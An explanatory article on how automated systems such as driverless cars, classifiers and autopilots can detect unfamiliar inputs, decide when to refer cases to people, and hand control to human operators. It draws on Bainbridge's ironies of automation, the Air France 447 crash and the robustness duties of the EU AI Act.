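Testers can estimate how likely they are to encounter a new kind of event. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past events whose kind has occurred only once. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events and 400 of them were the only one of their kind, the next unusual event has about a 4% chance of being of a new kind. The estimate doesn't show what the new events will be or how dangerous they are.

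Since nobody can finish such a test before putting cars on the road, regulators have to accept some uncertainty. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that cars released early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but a crash by an unready car could turn the public against all driverless cars.

### Three ways to measure unfamiliarity

Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch what testing missed. Many detectors use numbers that a neural network computes anyway. An image classifier gives each label it knows a score, z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

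p(label) = exp(z of that label) / sum of exp(z) over all labels

The simplest detector flags any input for which the network's highest class probability is low. Its weakness is that the probabilities must add up to 1, so a network trained to recognize only cats, dogs and horses must divide 100% among them even if the photograph shows a toaster.

An energy score instead uses the size of the scores:

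energy = −ln(sum of exp(z) over all labels)

In this invented example, softmax can't tell the two pictures apart, but energy can. A higher energy means a less familiar input.

| Picture | Scores for cat, dog and horse | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10, 5, 2 | 99.3% | −10.0 |
| Toaster | 3, −2, −5 | 99.3% | −3.0 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same for both pictures. The toaster's scores are all 7 points lower, which suggests that the toaster matches none of the labels well.

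Other methods treat the values inside the network as coordinates in a feature space and measure how far a new input lies from the training examples. A common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another a standard deviation of 10, a difference of 5 is very unusual in the first but ordinary in the second.

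More elaborate methods aren't reliably better. Hodge and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Averly and Chao in which no method was best on every set of images or every model, and plain softmax confidence did best overall.

All three methods can miss an unfamiliar object that shares its shape or texture with a familiar one, because the network may compute almost the same values for both. They can also react to differences that don't matter. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings may make its network very uncertain, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to collisions. If the right answer changes while the input stays the same, as when a town lowers a speed limit, the picture contains nothing unusual to detect.

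Large models trained on pictures and text have improved the detection of unfamiliar input. In one experiment that Hodge and colleagues review, CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, was over 90% accurate at detecting unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones. But the researchers had given it the names of the unfamiliar categories, which developers can do only for categories they already expect. Such models may also have seen the supposedly unfamiliar images during training, which would make them look better than they are.

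### When a system should decline to answer

A program also needs a rule for when to refer a case to a person. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived one in the 1950s and developed it further in 1970. Let p be the probability that the program's best answer is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a referral. The program should refer the case when

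(1 − p) × E > R, or equivalently p < 1 − R / E

A program's threshold for asking a person should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a dictation program counts asking the user to confirm a word as a penalty of 1. If a wrong word on a shopping list carries a penalty of 5, the program should ask whenever its confidence is below 80%. If a wrong word in a drug dose carries a penalty of 10,000, it should ask whenever its confidence is below 99.99%. Someone still has to tell the program which penalty applies.

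Chow's rule is optimal only if p is accurate, and p is often inaccurate on unfamiliar input. If an error is 100 times as bad as a referral, the threshold is 99%, so the classifier above would label the toaster a cat instead of referring it to a person. KataGo's estimates of over 99% shortly before it lost its stones would also have passed this threshold. The rule works best on familiar but ambiguous cases, such as a blurred letter that could be an O or a Q.

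The burden of a referral, R, can also change, as it did when requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff. If people get a share q of referred cases wrong, the program should refer a case only when (1 − p) × E is greater than R + q × E.

### Why most alarms are false

Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, so even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs:

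| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. On a camera that takes ten pictures a second, a 5% rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average.

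One remedy is to require several alarms in a row, but this helps much less than it would if the errors were independent. Pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a black ceiling that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two as well. If the errors were independent, requiring three alarms would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.0125% while still catching 86% of unfamiliar situations, and about 87% of alarms would be real.

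Hodge and colleagues consider missed cases more important than a detector's overall score in safety-critical work. They add that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. In a car, false alarms can also cause needless braking, as Uber feared.

### What detection adds to a safety argument

Before regulators or customers accept a safety-critical system, its makers often have to present a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In an October 2025 review, Hodge and colleagues find a role for detecting unfamiliar input at several stages. Developers can use a detector to find gaps in the training data and, during testing, to locate kinds of input on which the model performs poorly. They can also make the detector's accuracy a condition of release. Once the system is in use, the detector can show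 when the assumptions behind the safety case no longer hold.

For this to count as evidence, developers have to state in advance how well the detector must perform, for example, how many false alarms they will accept at a given detection rate. A requirement for "a robust OOD detector" would be too vague to test.

The evidence is still limited. A detector's measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose, and they can't choose the ones nobody thought of, which matter most. Few of the studies in the review report how long detection takes, and even fewer report the longest time it could take, which matters for a car that has a second to react. Most also measure the effect on a single component rather than the whole system, but the presence or absence of an alarm about an unusual picture doesn't show whether the car is safe.

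### Bainbridge's ironies

The last resort is often a person. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined this arrangement in factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks are usually the hardest, and automation makes people worse at them.

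Operators lose skill without practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot and had to correct repeatedly. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become inexperienced again. Yet operators usually take over because something is wrong, and that demands more skill than normal operation.

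People also need time to understand what is going on. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was running. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information, as the Patriot crews did.

Watching for rare failures is also hard. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. This somewhat overstates the experiments by Norman Mackworth that she cites, in which people missed more signals after the first half hour but still noticed most of them. But missing more signals is serious when one miss can kill, as in Tempe. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

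She suggested that operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she also suggested that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, she thought it should be automatic. Machines that can't simply stop, such as aircraft, need either a reliable automatic response or a well-practised manual one that gives the operator time to think.

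Bainbridge also thought that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. A system can fail obviously and still degrade gradually, as engineers want, if it reports how much it is compensating.

Her final irony is that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Companies have a reason to train them less, since training looks like an unnecessary expense when a system rarely fails.

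### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs what happened over the Atlantic early the next morning. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected.

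| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | One copilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 0:46 | A stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 1:37 | The captain returns at about this time |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea; everyone aboard dies |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots usually recover by lowering the nose. The flight controls normally prevent a stall whatever the pilot does, but when the speed readings failed, the computers switched to a mode without that protection. The crew had to fly by hand in turbulence, at night and at high altitude, with unreliable speed displays. The copilot kept raising the nose after the stall warning sounded.

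The warning then became misleading. It stopped at about the time the captain came in, although the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. When the measured speed was very low, the computers ignored the sensors that measure the wings' angle, so there was no warning in the worst part of the stall. When the copilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The captain had less than three minutes to make sense of this, and he had missed the beginning. The aviation magazine Flying quotes BEA's description of a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

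The pilots' records fit Bainbridge's concern about practice. In the previous 30 days, the copilot at the controls had flown 61 hours but made only two take-offs and one landing. The autopilot does most of the other flying on a long flight. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* states that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with doubtful speed readings. The claim about speed readings is too broad, because BEA's records show that both had done a simulator exercise on doubtful airspeed within the previous six months. The captain's records also list a stall exercise at 33,000 feet, but he was out of the cockpit when the stall began.

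Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and flown on safely, so the accident doesn't show that such handovers usually fail. The crew's errors also contributed, since keeping roughly the same nose angle and engine power would probably have kept the aircraft flying until the readings returned. But the autopilot's designers had left this to the crew. Software that held the angle and power steady for half a minute might have given the crew the time that Bainbridge recommended, though it would have needed a safe way to cope with turbulence.

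The autopilot disconnected as designed when the speed readings disagreed, so detection worked. The disaster followed from the handover to the pilots. BEA's 41 recommendations included changes to pilot training, flight simulators and cockpit design.

### The duty of robustness in EU law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, within it and in its surroundings. The article lists backup systems and fail-safe plans among the ways to do this. Article 14 also requires providers to make human oversight possible, including by helping overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system.

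The robustness duty does not yet apply. Article 15 was among the duties whose dates the European Commission proposed to change, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The final amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products or serving as their safety components.

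These dates don't apply to every product. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few articles of the Act, not including Article 15, apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and civil aircraft. A robotaxi or an airliner's autopilot therefore remains mainly subject to vehicle or aviation rules. For products in Section A, the Commission can limit the duty where other EU law already gives at least equal protection.

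If a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the amendments also require the original provider to tell that company about the system's known limitations and failure modes. This could help when a program moves from low-stakes work to dangerous work. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't define an "appropriate" level of robustness. The amendments require the Commission to ask Europe's standards bodies, without undue delay, for standards that would help companies comply.
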